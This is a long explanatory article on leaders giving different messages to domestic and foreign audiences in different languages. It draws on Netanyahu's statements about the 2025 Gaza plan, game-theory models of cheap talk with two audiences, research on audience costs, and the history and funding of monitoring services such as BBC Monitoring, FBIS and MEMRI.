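# Monitoring what leaders say in different languages to domestic and foreign audiences

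## How language keeps a leader's audiences apart

Political leaders often speak to voters in one language and to foreign governments, journalists and donors in another. Most listeners follow only one, so a leader can stress different things to each group, leave something out for one of them, or promise one group the opposite of what the other has heard. Monitors, which include news agencies, research institutes, government services and a few private individuals, try to counter this by tracking foreign-language media and publishing translations.

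Audience separation means that each audience hears its own message and cannot easily hear the other's. Closed meetings and local radio stations can produce it too, but language lets a leader speak in public without most foreigners understanding. Monitors compare the versions side by side, a method that also works on chatbots, whose answers to a political question can vary with the language of the question.

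### The Gaza plan in English and in Hebrew

On 29 September 2025 the White House published a 20-point plan to end the war in Gaza, which had begun when the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. President Donald Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the plan that afternoon. Netanyahu spoke English throughout, apart from a Hebrew blessing at the end, according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential papers. "I support your plan to end the war in Gaza," he told Trump. He then listed its stages: a "modest withdrawal", the release of all hostages within 72 hours, an international body to disarm Hamas and, if that body succeeded, "further withdrawals linked to the extent of disarmament and demilitarization". Israel would stay in a "security perimeter" for the foreseeable future. Trump offered him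 a question from a friendly Israeli reporter, but the two men agreed to take none.

A few hours later Netanyahu posted a video in Hebrew on his Telegram channel. *After White House tour, Israel's Netanyahu delivers comments that clash* (2025), by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, quotes it at length in English. He told Israelis that the whole world was now pressing Hamas to accept the terms he and Trump had set and to free the hostages while the army "remains in most of the territory". According to *M007-ISRAEL DECLARACIONES NETANYAHU* (2025), a script from the video agency Atlas News, a reporter asked him about agreeing to a Palestinian state. "Absolutely not," he replied, adding that this was not in the agreement.

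Shelton and Kapoor (2025), in *Middle East*, a live report for the German broadcaster DW, wrote that the video seemed to contradict core points of the plan, including the withdrawal of Israeli troops and the eventual creation of a Palestinian state. According to the opposition leader Yair Lapid, quoted in Middle East Eye's *Netanyahu says Israeli forces will not be leaving Gaza amid domestic backlash* (2025), Netanyahu says "yes" before the cameras in Washington and "but" when he returns. Readers can check how far that is true against the plan's text, which Reuters reproduces in *US President Donald J. Trump's plan to end the Gaza conflict* (2025).

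| Subject | The plan | Netanyahu in English | Netanyahu in Hebrew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The army while hostages come home | Pulls back to an agreed line, then holds it (point 3) | A "modest withdrawal" | Stays in most of Gaza |
| The army afterwards | Leaves in stages tied to demilitarisation, except for a perimeter that it keeps until Gaza is secure (point 16) | Further withdrawals as Hamas disarms; perimeter for the foreseeable future | No mention of the later stages in the longest rendering |
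| A Palestinian state | Conditions "may finally be in place" for a pathway to one, after reforms (point 19) | Recognition would reward terrorists; no mention of the pathway | He did not agree to one and opposes it |
| What the visit achieved | | The plan meets Israel's war aims | Hamas, rather than Israel, is now isolated |

The Hebrew sentence ties the army's presence to the release of the hostages. The plan does leave Israeli troops inside Gaza at that moment, so the sentence is compatible with the plan's first stage. The video leaves out the later stages. An Israeli who saw only that clip would not have learned that the prime minister had spoken in English the same day of further withdrawals down to a perimeter. The omission is serious because those withdrawals were the part of the bargain that his coalition disliked most. The Hebrew sentence contradicts the plan only if he meant that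 the army would stay in most of Gaza for good, because under point 16 Israel "will not occupy or annex Gaza". Even the longest rendering of his words does not settle whether he meant that.

The popular version of the story is weaker on statehood, because Netanyahu gave both audiences the same answer. He rejected a Palestinian state in English at the White House a few hours before he rejected it in Hebrew, and Trump told the same White House audience that his guest had been "very clear" about it, according to the Center for Israel Education's (2025) transcript. Three days earlier, Netanyahu had told the General Assembly, also in English, that giving the Palestinians a state was "sheer madness", as the United Nations' *UNGA80 / ISRAEL* (2025) records. That answer conflicts with point 19 of the plan he had just endorsed at the White House, which he did not mention in either language. His claim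 that the agreement did not include a state is defensible as far as it goes, because point 19 is not a firm commitment, as The Jewish Chronicle (2025), a British newspaper, pointed out. But the plan does name statehood as a possible outcome, and a viewer of the video would not have learned that from it.

The boast about isolating Hamas is emphasis. It promises nothing and takes nothing back.

Netanyahu's English remarks also differed from the plan's English text. In Washington he declared that Israel would "retain security responsibility" in Gaza, while point 15 makes an international force the long-term solution for internal security. Foreign listeners, too, heard a version that favored his position. The plan was vague enough to allow this, and Sachs (2025), in *Peace in the Middle East — or constructive ambiguity in reverse*, did not consider it a model of diplomatic detail. Other parties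 interpreted it in the opposite direction. The American envoy Steve Witkoff, asked whether it assured Palestinian self-determination, answered "Of course", and eight Arab and Muslim foreign ministers welcomed it in a statement that called for "full Israeli withdrawal". Both statements appear in The Times of Israel's *Sept. 29* (2025).

Any explanation of why Netanyahu cut his message this way is partly guesswork, and theories of speaking to two audiences offer more than one. But the pressure he faced at home is documented. His finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, called the plan a "resounding diplomatic failure". In *Hamas has yet to agree to the Gaza plan*, a commentary in the newspaper Israel Hayom, Avitan Cohen (2025) argued that the prime minister would have to convince his ministers that his acceptance was "merely lip service".

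Language did little to keep the two audiences apart. Netanyahu posted on open channels, and by the next day newsrooms in several countries had his words in English. But English speakers depended on those newsrooms to notice the video, translate it and print the relevant part, whereas Israelis could routinely read about the White House event in Hebrew. This kind of separation comes from effort and delay, which are seldom equal for both audiences.

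### What counts as divergence

Divergence is a difference in substance between two versions of a message, whether a contradiction, an omission or a changed commitment. The Gaza case contains one clear divergence between English and Hebrew, where one version leaves out the later withdrawals. It also contains one possible contradiction about withdrawals, but no divergence on statehood. The difference between Witkoff's and Netanyahu's readings of the plan doesn't count as divergence because each man was speaking for himself.

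A change of tone between languages is not in itself a contradiction. The next day, Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister preparing to run against Netanyahu, issued a statement in Hebrew and English (The Times of Israel, 2025). In Hebrew he called the deal a difficult but necessary step and lamented both the apology to Qatar and the release of prisoners he described as murderous terrorists. The English part was a thank-you in which he called Trump "a true friend to Israel". It did not contradict the Hebrew, and he did not withdraw his support for the deal in either language. He would have contradicted himself if he had told Americans that he was content with every term.

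A change of mind is harder to rule out, because people do revise their positions and the later statement often happens to be in the other language. A change of mind is unlikely if the statements were made only a few hours apart and nothing happened in between that would explain a reversal. The speaker's record also helps. In November 2025, according to The National (2025), Netanyahu said he had for decades been rebuffing attempts to establish a Palestinian state, which fits what he had said in both languages in September.

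Netanyahu's position on withdrawal is a more awkward case. Between September 2025 and August 2026, his condition changed from gradual to complete disarmament. In September 2025 he linked further withdrawals to the extent of disarmament, so partial disarmament might have led to partial withdrawal. By August 2026 the ceasefire had more or less held for ten months, and Israel still controlled about half of Gaza (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trump had by then announced a new deal with Hamas, but Netanyahu rejected the 15-point plan at a meeting with his ministers and insisted on "genuine disarmament, not fictitious disarmament" before any pullback (Rosman, 2026). In a Hebrew video on Facebook, he ruled out leaving the current lines until Hamas was "completely disarmed" (translated by JNS, 2026).

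That is a change in commitment over time, but hardly a private message to Israelis. Netanyahu disagreed openly with Washington. In remarks quoted by PBS News, he said of an American draft, "We did not agree." In DW's *Netanyahu says no to Gaza peace plan* (2026), the correspondent Tania Krämer thought he was sending a message to his own constituency. He may well have been, but a leader can speak for the benefit of voters at home without telling foreigners anything different. The public statements don't show whether he changed his mind during those ten months or had never intended more than the first pullback. How his government presented the October ceasefire at home gives some support to the second possibility. According to RAND's *The Gaza Cease-Fire Deal Is Hardly the Total Victory Netanyahu Promised* (2025), the selling points were that troops would remain in most of Gaza even after the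 hostages' release and that there was no firm timeline for leaving.

### The five steps of monitoring

A monitor collects statements, selects some of them, translates those, compares them with another version and publishes the result. Any one of these five steps can fail even when the others go well.

Collecting means recording what a leader said, with the date, the channel and preferably the whole recording. It usually fails when part of the record is missing and the monitor fills the gap with a clip or somebody else's write-up. Jago News' *Netanyahu insists Israel will 'forcibly resist' Palestinian statehood* includes a passage from the September video that the longer rendering lacks. In that passage, Netanyahu describes demands that the army leave Gaza and let Hamas recover, and answers, "It's not happening." That line would considerably strengthen the case for a contradiction, though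 he might have been refusing only Hamas's terms. But the article is a rewrite that calls Trump the "former" president, so a careful monitor would check the video before relying on the passage.

Selection, the choice of which statements to translate, can produce a one-sided picture. In the two days around the announcement, Smotrich attacked the plan and the communications minister, Shlomo Karhi, vowed that a Palestinian state would never arise, while the Shas party leader Aryeh Deri, the Knesset speaker Amir Ohana, the tourism minister and several opposition leaders welcomed it. Even if every translation were accurate, a monitor who translated only Smotrich and Karhi would lead foreign readers to think Israel had refused the plan, and one who translated only the others would lead them to think Israel was almost united behind it.

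At the third step, translation, the typical failure is a rendering that alters the substance, and disputes over inaccurate translation often begin with small differences in wording. Several possible examples appeared within a day of the September video. In most English versions the army stays in "most of" Gaza, but in The Jewish Chronicle's it "stays in the Strip". TRT World has Netanyahu "firmly opposed" to a Palestinian state, and *Netanyahu says no Palestinian state in Trump talks* (2025), from the Lebanese news site Naharnet, has "strongly oppose". DW has "forcibly resist", which suggests soldiers to an English reader. Naharnet also has him promising to recover all the hostages "alive and well", where TRT World has "both living and dead". TRT World's version is far more plausible, given that Trump had spoken that afternoon of some 32 bodies.

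The most common mistake in comparing statements across languages is to match a statement with something other than its counterpart, such as a speech from another month, an early draft or a document that the leader did not write. TRT World compared the Hebrew video with points 16 and 19 of the plan and found that it conflicted with both. It summarised his English remarks as support for the plan and left out his opposition to statehood in the same speech, so its readers could not see that he had taken the same position on statehood in both languages. Drafts can also mislead. The security analyst H.A. Hellyer told DW that the plan shown to Arab states a week earlier had differed significantly on withdrawal, statehood and the disarmament of Hamas, so an Arab minister and an Israeli one might each have been faithful to a different text.

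Finally, outlets that publish a leader's words tend to err by overstating them. Middle East Eye's headline had Netanyahu saying that Israeli forces "will not be leaving Gaza". The quotation beneath it is narrower, saying that the army will remain in most of the Strip while the hostages come out, and the article notes an apparent ambiguity in the plan's language. Most people who see a headline never read that far. An outlet's politics are separate from its accuracy. TRT World's article is strongly hostile to Israel, but it has the fullest English text of the video.

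### Language models and the same comparison

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a stretch of text, and so can write answers to questions. The text a user types in is the prompt. Developers build a language model in two main phases. They first train it on very large bodies of text, from which it acquires grammar, facts and the habits of argument common in that text. They then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This later training shapes how polite the model is, what it declines to discuss and how it handles contested political questions.

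The first phase of training usually includes text in many languages, so the same model can take a question in Hebrew, English or Arabic and reply in that language. A researcher can translate a question, put it to the model in each language on the same day, and repeat this as often as needed, without waiting for a politician to address both audiences. Ordinary users rarely compare answers across languages, because someone who asks in Hebrew has no particular reason to wonder what answer an English speaker got.

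## Why leaders tell two audiences different things, and what publicity changes

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that speakers can make without giving anything up, that bind nobody, and that listeners can't check. Much of what politicians say about their plans is cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when listeners have reason to believe such claims, and whether it matters if the speaker addresses two audiences together or separately. Their model, which is small enough to work through by hand, shows why publishing a translation can make a leader more honest in one situation and make the leader's statements uninformative in another.

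### A speaker and two listeners

The speaker knows which of two states of the world holds, but his two listeners do not. Each listener has to choose between two actions, one that suits her in state 1 and one that suits her in state 2. The speaker cares about both listeners' choices. The state can be a fact about his own plans. In one of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a boss knows which of two employees he will promote.

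Suppose a prime minister has privately decided either to withdraw his army from some territory (state 1) or to keep it there (state 2). He speaks to two audiences, a foreign government that gives him aid and the public at home. Let v1 be what he gains if the foreign government believes the truth rather than the opposite when he plans to withdraw, and let v2 be the same gain when he plans to stay. Let w1 and w2 be the corresponding gains from the public. A negative number means that he does better when that audience believes something false.

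If he talks only to the foreign government, he will be honest in both states only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative. If v2 is negative, he will promise a withdrawal whether he means to go or stay, and a government that understands his incentives will learn nothing from the promise. A reason to lie in one state therefore makes his statements uninformative in both. The same holds for w1 and w2 when he talks only to the public at home.

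In public, the speaker gives both audiences the same message, so his gains from them add up. Honesty then requires that v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 are both non-negative. A speaker with good reason to be honest with each audience separately always meets these conditions, but a speaker who would not be honest with either audience in private can meet them too.

### How exposure can inform or silence

Suppose a prime minister's payoffs from telling the truth are v = (3, −1) with a foreign government and w = (−2, 2) with the public at home. The first number in each pair applies if he plans to withdraw, the second if he plans to stay, and lying gives him 0. In private, he tells the foreign government that he will withdraw, whatever he plans, because admitting that he will stay would give him −1. He tells the public at home that he will stay, whatever he plans, because admitting that he will withdraw would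 give him −2. Then a translator starts publishing each speech in the other audience's language, so he effectively has to give one speech to both. Telling both the truth gives him 3 − 2 = 1 if he plans to withdraw and −1 + 2 = 1 if he plans to stay. Lying to both would give him 0, so he tells the truth.

| His real plan | Truth to both | Same lie to both | "Withdraw" abroad, "stay" at home, both believed |
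| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When a speaker is tempted to lie to two audiences in opposite directions, the temptations cancel out if both are listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and they suggest that a politician with liberal and conservative constituents may be in this position.

The last column of the table shows why a speaker would want to keep audiences apart. A double message that works gives him two or three times the payoff of telling the truth. It can't work in the model, because listeners there know his incentives and ignore him. A double message is worthwhile only if some listeners are more trusting than the model assumes.

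Now suppose v = (1, 1) and w = (−3, 1). The prime minister gains from telling the foreign government the truth in both states, so a private channel between them works. At home, he loses 3 if people learn of a planned withdrawal. Once a translator makes the channel public, admitting the withdrawal brings him 1 − 3 = −2, and denying it brings him 0. He now says "stay" whether or not he plans to withdraw, so the foreign government loses the information it used to get and the public at home gains none.

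Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and their examples include treaty negotiations and summits. They write that if every negotiating statement were public, that might leave "only vacuous posturing". Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, mentions a case of roughly this kind. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages, but the talks collapsed as soon as they became public. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a more elaborate model of recurring conflict, has a similar result for peace overtures. In the model, private back-channels make new conflicts less likely without prolonging stalemates, while the value of a public gesture depends on how the audiences interpret it.

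The outcome can depend on how much each relationship matters to the leader, which a translator cannot look up. If the foreign government in the back-channel example were four times as important to him, with v = (4, 4), the sums would be 1 and 5, and he would be honest in public despite the trouble at home.

### Trusting and suspicious listeners

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the model with 48 Princeton students, who played for money. Each student played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, with new partners and roles every round. The speaker saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a one-word message, and then the listeners chose their actions.

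In the game designed to produce mutual discipline, speakers told the truth in 43% of private rounds with one type of listener and 62.5% with the other. When both listeners heard the same message, speakers told the truth 94% of the time, which is very close to what Farrell and Gibbons predicted.

Listeners in those private rounds should have ignored the message, which would have meant acting on it about half the time, but they acted on it 81% and 85% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think the conflict was harder to spot in these games because the speaker had a reason to lie in only one of the two states. So the outcomes in the profitable column of the table are possible after all. These listeners also had access to the speaker's payoffs, while most people know less about a foreign prime minister's incentives.

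Publicity also made listeners suspicious. In the subversion game, the listener whose interests matched the speaker's acted on his message 97% of the time in private. After a second listener with opposed interests joined, that fell to 22%, and she usually did the opposite of what the message implied. Speakers still told the truth in 80% of those public rounds, so the listener's suspicion caused much of the damage.

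In another game, the speaker's interests were close enough to one listener's to keep him honest with both. Speakers told the truth 92% of the time, but the listeners whose interests conflicted with theirs acted on it only 17% of the time. These listeners seem to have focused on their own conflict with the speaker and overlooked the other listener. Such mistakes became less common with practice. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues also found that public communication makes speakers more honest, though much less than the theory predicts.

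### Leaders who expect a translator

A leader who knows that a translator will publish his home speech abroad is already speaking in public, so the calculations for public statements apply. If exposure were certain, leaders would stop telling the two audiences different things. But exposure is usually uncertain, and Farrell and Gibbons did not model that.

Suppose that in the withdrawal example both audiences are trusting, exposure happens with probability p, and a leader caught in a contradiction gets nothing from either side. When he plans to withdraw, the double message is worth 3(1 − p) on average and honesty is worth 1, so he should keep up the double message unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. When he plans to stay, the threshold is one in two, so an occasional translation would not deter him in either case.

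The prime minister can also be vague. A listener who learns nothing still has to act, and she goes by how likely each state seems and which mistake would be worse for her. Suppose the foreign government prepares for a withdrawal by default because it would hate to miss a real one, while the public at home assumes the army will stay. The prime minister then gets 3 or 2 for saying nothing definite, the same as he would get from a successful double message, and the translator has no contradiction to publish. Farrell and Gibbons show that a speaker in this position may prefer to "remain inscrutable" even though honest public talk is possible. The vague wording of the Gaza plan had a similar effect.

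Exposure may achieve just as little when listeners dismiss the other version as theatre. The foreign government reads a translation of the home speech and decides that the leader had to say it to satisfy voters, while the voters assume that he had to give the foreign speech to get money. Both audiences then keep their original views despite having seen both versions.

The model's most reassuring result, that a speaker who is honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public, can also fail under different assumptions. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types of speaker and found cases where the speaker conveys information in private but nothing he says in public is credible. According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, a speaker who can prove his claims may reveal everything in private but not in public, and mutual discipline no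 longer occurs. A leader who can show his counterpart a signed order is closer to that situation than to cheap talk.

### Bargaining at two tables

In Putnam's two-level game, the home audience can veto an agreement as well as listen. A leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with parties, ministries, interest groups and his own advisers. Anything he agrees to at the first table needs approval at the second, either through a formal vote or through the cooperation of the people who must carry it out. Putnam called the set of all agreements that would get that approval the win-set.

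A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it also weakens the negotiator, because the other side knows how much he could concede. A leader therefore gains from looking constrained. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would need the votes of at least 67 senators. A defiant speech to voters can serve the same purpose if foreigners hear about it, so a leader who gives one for that reason will want it translated.

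Putnam's main case shows how misleading a leader's statements to a domestic audience can be. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, agreed to stimulate the economy by 1% of national product. In public he acted reluctant to the end. Officials in his office had been arguing for a stimulus since early that year, partly with the 1980 elections in mind, but they could not overcome opposition from the finance ministry, the junior coalition party and the central bank. The summit let Schmidt present a policy he wanted as a concession, and only his closest advisers suspected that he wanted it. Anyone who believed what he told Germans would have expected him to stall, but he carried out the deal.

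Putnam thought that the people at both tables, domestic and international, "will tolerate some differences in rhetoric", but only up to a point, because "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't". He also distinguished leaders who choose to break a promise from those who cannot get it approved at home. The Japanese prime minister Eisaku Satō, for example, was unable to keep a promise he made to President Nixon over textiles. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two cases apart, especially as a leader who changed his mind has an incentive to blame his parliament. A broken promise to a foreign government is therefore weak evidence that the leader was lying when he made it.

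### Do voters punish inconsistency?

A leader's statement is more credible when going back on it would hurt the leader. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled international crises in which a leader who backs down suffers "audience costs" that grow as the public confrontation continues. An opponent can therefore learn something from a leader's willingness to go on. By the same reasoning, a vow that voters heard and will remember should be more credible than a promise to a foreign audience that voters never heard about. Translating the foreign promise for voters at home may make it harder for the leader to break.

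All this assumes that voters care whether leaders follow through on what they say. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) describes a survey experiment in which 1,127 American adults read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in the other he threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out.

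Politicians seem to expect this reaction. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave nearly the same story to 47 British members of parliament. Among those told that the prime minister made an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those told that the prime minister stayed out. The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 percentage points. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues later repeated the audience-cost experiment and three others in seven democracies, including Israel, India and Nigeria, and found that the results generally held (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, 2024).

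Historians of real crises have found much less evidence that voters punish leaders for bluffing. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked at crises since 1945 and found hardly any cases. Leaders mostly hedge their threats, which leaves them a way out. Snyder and Borghard also found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In their view, the public cares more about the policy itself than about whether the leader's words and deeds match. Chaudoin (2012) makes the same point with the example of a worker who will lose her job if her representative adopts a certain policy, and who will object to it whatever he said beforehand.

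The survey and historical findings would both fit a real but modest audience cost. If leaders fear audience costs, they will avoid bluffing, and historians will find few punished bluffs, as Tomz points out. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders avoid bluffs mainly because bluffing is bad policy. A survey also focuses attention on the broken threat, while real voters have prices, casualties and party loyalties to think about.

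The experiment is only a rough guide to double messages, because Tomz's president made a threat and dropped it rather than telling foreigners the opposite of what he told Americans. Some of the 16-point gap may also reflect dislike of his making the threat at all. If Snyder and Borghard are right that voters care mainly about substance, a leader loses support at home when voters dislike what he told foreigners and think he meant it. Voters who prefer what he told them, and trust him to act on it, may not mind that he misled foreigners on their behalf.

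### China's inside and outside

Most double messages are improvised, but the Chinese Communist Party has a standing principle for separating audiences, *neiwai youbie* (roughly, "inside and outside are different"). It applies to the handling of foreigners in general, and in propaganda work it separates internal from external propaganda. (The Chinese word, *xuanchuan*, also covers publicity and is less negative than the English one.) The *People's Daily* is written in Chinese for readers at home, while *China Daily*, launched in 1981, is written in English for foreigners. The State Council Information Office, which dates from 1991, is responsible for explaining China to the world. Some documents circulate only among officials.

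The separation is partly an ordinary editorial choice, since foreign readers lack the background that Chinese readers have and would find an article full of party formulas boring. Separate versions also make it easy to leave something out of one or to alter a commitment, though the existence of two newspapers does not show that they contradict each other.

Foreigners who know about the principle have good reason to discount what the party writes for them. The Chinese text may not reliably show policy either, because internal propaganda is also meant to persuade, and a fierce article may be published to satisfy nationalist readers. Material for domestic readers is also harder to keep from foreigners now, since much of it is on open websites where anyone who reads Chinese can find it.

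### Which version to believe

Many people who follow foreign media assume that leaders tell the truth in their own language, and there is some reason to think so. A leader usually owes his position to people at home, who understand him without translation and can punish him for breaking a promise. He may face few consequences for breaking a promise made in English to a visiting envoy.

Equally real incentives can make the foreign version more reliable. A home speech may be a bargaining move or a show of reluctance, as it was with Schmidt. Foreign promises can also bind leaders, because other governments can retaliate or refuse to deal again if a leader breaks them. At the same Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices. He kept the promise despite continued opposition from his closest political aides, and Putnam reports that the pledge was instrumental in the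 decision. In both cases the foreign version was the better guide. But Putnam picked Bonn because it was an unusually successful summit, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a leader's statement is informative only if what he tells that audience depends on what he plans to do. The language he uses doesn't matter. In the back-channel example, the prime minister tells the foreign government the truth, and his statements at home are uninformative. If the two audiences swapped places, the home version would be the reliable one. In the example where he tells foreigners "withdraw" and voters "stay", neither statement is informative. Voters who want the army to stay in place learn very little when a leader promises to keep it there, but if he tells them he is going to pull it out, they should probably believe him.

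By that standard, Netanyahu's two September 2025 statements about withdrawal are weak evidence, since each was roughly what its audience wanted to hear. His rejection of a Palestinian state is stronger evidence, because he also expressed it while standing beside the sponsor of a plan that raised the possibility of one.

A leader's choice of audience may also be informative. Farrell and Gibbons ask what a listener should conclude when someone tells her in private what he could have said in public, but they leave the question open because their two-state model is too simple to answer it. A monitor faces the same question when a leader skips the international press conference and gives the news to a local radio station. He may be hiding something from foreigners, or he may just want to reach the station's listeners.

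## The organisations that monitor and translate foreign statements

In June 1982 the national organiser of Britain's leading disarmament campaign gave an interview to Radio Moscow while visiting the Soviet Union. She said that the official Soviet Peace Committee supported its government, while her own group opposed the British one, "because the Soviet Government is in favour of peace". Few people in Britain are likely to have been listening, but BBC Monitoring, the part of the BBC that follows foreign media, included the interview in its Summary of World Broadcasts. A researcher gave the transcript to Julian Lewis, who was campaigning against the disarmers and later became a Conservative member of parliament. Lewis (2025) quoted her in a House of Commons debate on the service's future, published as *BBC MONITORING SERVICE*.

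Her remark travelled that far because people Lewis had probably never met recorded it, judged it worth keeping and typed it up. The organisations that employ such people have a good deal of influence over which foreign statements others can compare.

### From the radio to the desk

A defence minister might promise foreign governments that his troops will leave a border district, then tell a provincial radio station in the local language that they never will. During the Cold War, the radio statement could have reached Washington through the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), the CIA's media-monitoring arm.

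One of about 20 FBIS stations would record the programme. These stations were usually attached to an American embassy, consulate or military command, and they worked openly, with the host government's consent. Their American and foreign staff kept only what met the requirements of the American intelligence agencies, so the minister's sentence might go no further unless somebody in Washington was interested in the border. The staff made this first selection before there was a translation for anyone else to review.

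Staff at the station translated urgent items on the spot. Much of the rest went to headquarters in Virginia for a more detailed translation, and about 700 outside contractors shared the work. FBIS then sent the English text to more than 700 recipients, including intelligence agencies, diplomats and the armed forces. An official who had the minister's earlier promise on file could now compare it with the translated statement.

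The official would still need to know whether the station belongs to the minister's party, whether the minister makes the same vow every month, and whether an editor cut the condition that followed it. Monitors learn such things by following the same outlets for years. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga that studies propaganda, says BBC Monitoring's staff rely on detailed knowledge of media sources and how they behave, as well as regional and linguistic expertise. They didn't always include that knowledge in their translations. *Navigating the Airwaves with BBC Monitoring Library* (Alexander, 2014) describes a subscription service that translated news "as reported" from 100 languages, with no analysis or editorial comment, so subscribers had to judge the reports for themselves.

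Outsiders find checking the hardest step to follow, because a finished translation seldom shows who compared it with the original. One exception is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, which opened in 2019 with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. CSET publishes English versions of Chinese government plans, regulations and other texts on technology, mainly for American policymakers. Each typically opens with a short description of the document, its Chinese title, the date of the translation, the names of the translator and the editor, and a link to the Chinese text, so readers can check any phrase they doubt. But CSET works from written documents, most of which Chinese institutions chose to publish, and a project of that kind would miss what a minister says on provincial radio.

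### Who pays for the state services

BBC Monitoring began work on 26 August 1939, a few days before the Second World War. FBIS followed in February 1941, when President Roosevelt directed $150,000 to a new service that would record, translate and analyse the propaganda that Germany, Italy and Japan were broadcasting to the United States by shortwave radio. Its wartime staff recorded the broadcasts on plastic discs and tracked some 60 "black" stations, which used false identities. German broadcasters, for example, posed as Americans in the Midwest.

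FBIS and BBC Monitoring worked closely together, for decades on alternate floors of Caversham Park, a country house near Reading, and divided the world's broadcasters between them. FBIS belonged to the CIA from the late 1940s, whereas the BBC hires BBC Monitoring's staff and directs its editorial work. The British government discusses its priorities with BBC Monitoring under a formal agreement.

The American service has become harder for outsiders to use. FBIS worked from public broadcasts but did not give its translations freely to the American public, often because of copyright. Some reached libraries and subscribers. In November 2005 the government turned FBIS into the Open Source Center, still within the CIA, with a broader brief to collect and analyse publicly available information. The CIA ended public access in 2013. The center's successor, the Open Source Enterprise, still exchanges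 material with BBC Monitoring under a memorandum the two review every year, as Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told Lewis in the 2025 debate. Historians can still read the old FBIS reports through paid library databases, but reporters can't get the service's translations of current broadcasts.

BBC Monitoring has had difficulty with funding. A government grant paid for it for its first 70 years. In 2010 the government decided that the BBC should fund it from the licence fee, the annual charge on British households with a television, and Cabinet Office funding stopped in 2013/14, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *BBC Monitoring*. The service cost about £25 million a year at the time. In January 2011 it announced that it would close 72 posts, about 16% of its staff, which implies a workforce of roughly 450 before the cut. More redundancies followed in 2016–17, and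 in 2018 the staff left Caversham Park for London, which meant the Americans had to leave the building too. The Commons defence committee, chaired by Lewis, had titled its report on these plans "Open Source Stupidity".

The cuts continued in January 2025, when the BBC World Service announced a plan to save about £6 million by cutting a net 130 posts, some of them at BBC Monitoring, according to the BBC. Advanced Television's *BBC World Service sets out £6m saving plan* (2025) reports that the World Service also promised to reinvest in "strategically important skills" at BBC Monitoring. In June 2026 the BBC gave details of the first 550 of up to 2,000 job cuts across the corporation. About 200 of the 550 are in BBC News, with a similar number to follow, according to Advanced Television's *BBC confirms first round of cuts* (2026). The figures cover whole divisions, so it is hard to tell how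 many of the cuts will be at BBC Monitoring.

Ministers have so far refused to bring the grant back. Lewis (2026), in *FCDO*, reproduces a written answer from February 2026 in which the junior minister Chris Elmore stated that the government gives BBC Monitoring no funding. A few days later Elmore (2026), in *BBC Monitoring*, clarified that the government provides no core funding but pays the full cost of any specific work it commissions. That arrangement could affect which statements are selected, because the government pays for answers to questions it already has, and the minister's remark on provincial radio is valuable because nobody thought to ask for it. The BBC's charter and its current agreement with the government both run out in 2027, so the two sides will soon have to negotiate again.

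### Fewer translations, more analysis

BBC Monitoring published 78,832 reports in 2024, or about 215 a day, according to Doughty. Alexander counted more than 3,000 sources in 2014. If the service still follows about that many, it produces about one report a day for every 14 sources, and each source may put out hundreds of items. Nearly everything said in the monitored media therefore stays in the original language.

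The 2024 total fell short of the original target. Doughty called this a deliberate and sensible shift from basic translation and summary towards analysis. Lewis had asked him for the targets and for monitoring figures that excluded analysis. Doughty gave neither in his speech, and replied that the reports do not always draw a clear line between monitoring and analysis.

For most officials, a good analysis is probably more useful than a pile of transcripts. It is less useful for comparing two versions of a promise, because an analyst's summary of the domestic speech can't show whether the leader said "most of the territory" or "the territory". An analyst who believes that the minister is posturing for voters may also leave out the one sentence that would have counted against that view, and the reader may not notice the assumption.

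### Private monitors

The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI) in Washington publishes for free the kind of material that the CIA stopped sharing. Yigal Carmon, a former Israeli intelligence officer who advised two prime ministers on counterterrorism, founded it in February 1998 with the political scientist Meyrav Wurmser. MEMRI's *About Us*, an undated profile that looks several years old, lists free archives of more than 8,000 reports and nearly 7,000 translated television clips. MEMRI translates from Arabic, Persian, Turkish, Urdu, Pashto and Dari, and added Russian in 2016. It publishes mainly in English and has smaller archives in other languages, including French, Spanish, Japanese and Hebrew.

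MEMRI is a charity, and around 2004 it got most of its money from some 250 private donors. Its policy then was to refuse government money, but in 2011 it accepted $200,000 from the US State Department. In 2021 it took in $9.2 million and spent $7.8 million, perhaps a quarter of what BBC Monitoring cost in 2016. Its readers include members of Congress, the armed forces, police counterterrorism units, newspapers and, by its own count, more than 500 universities.

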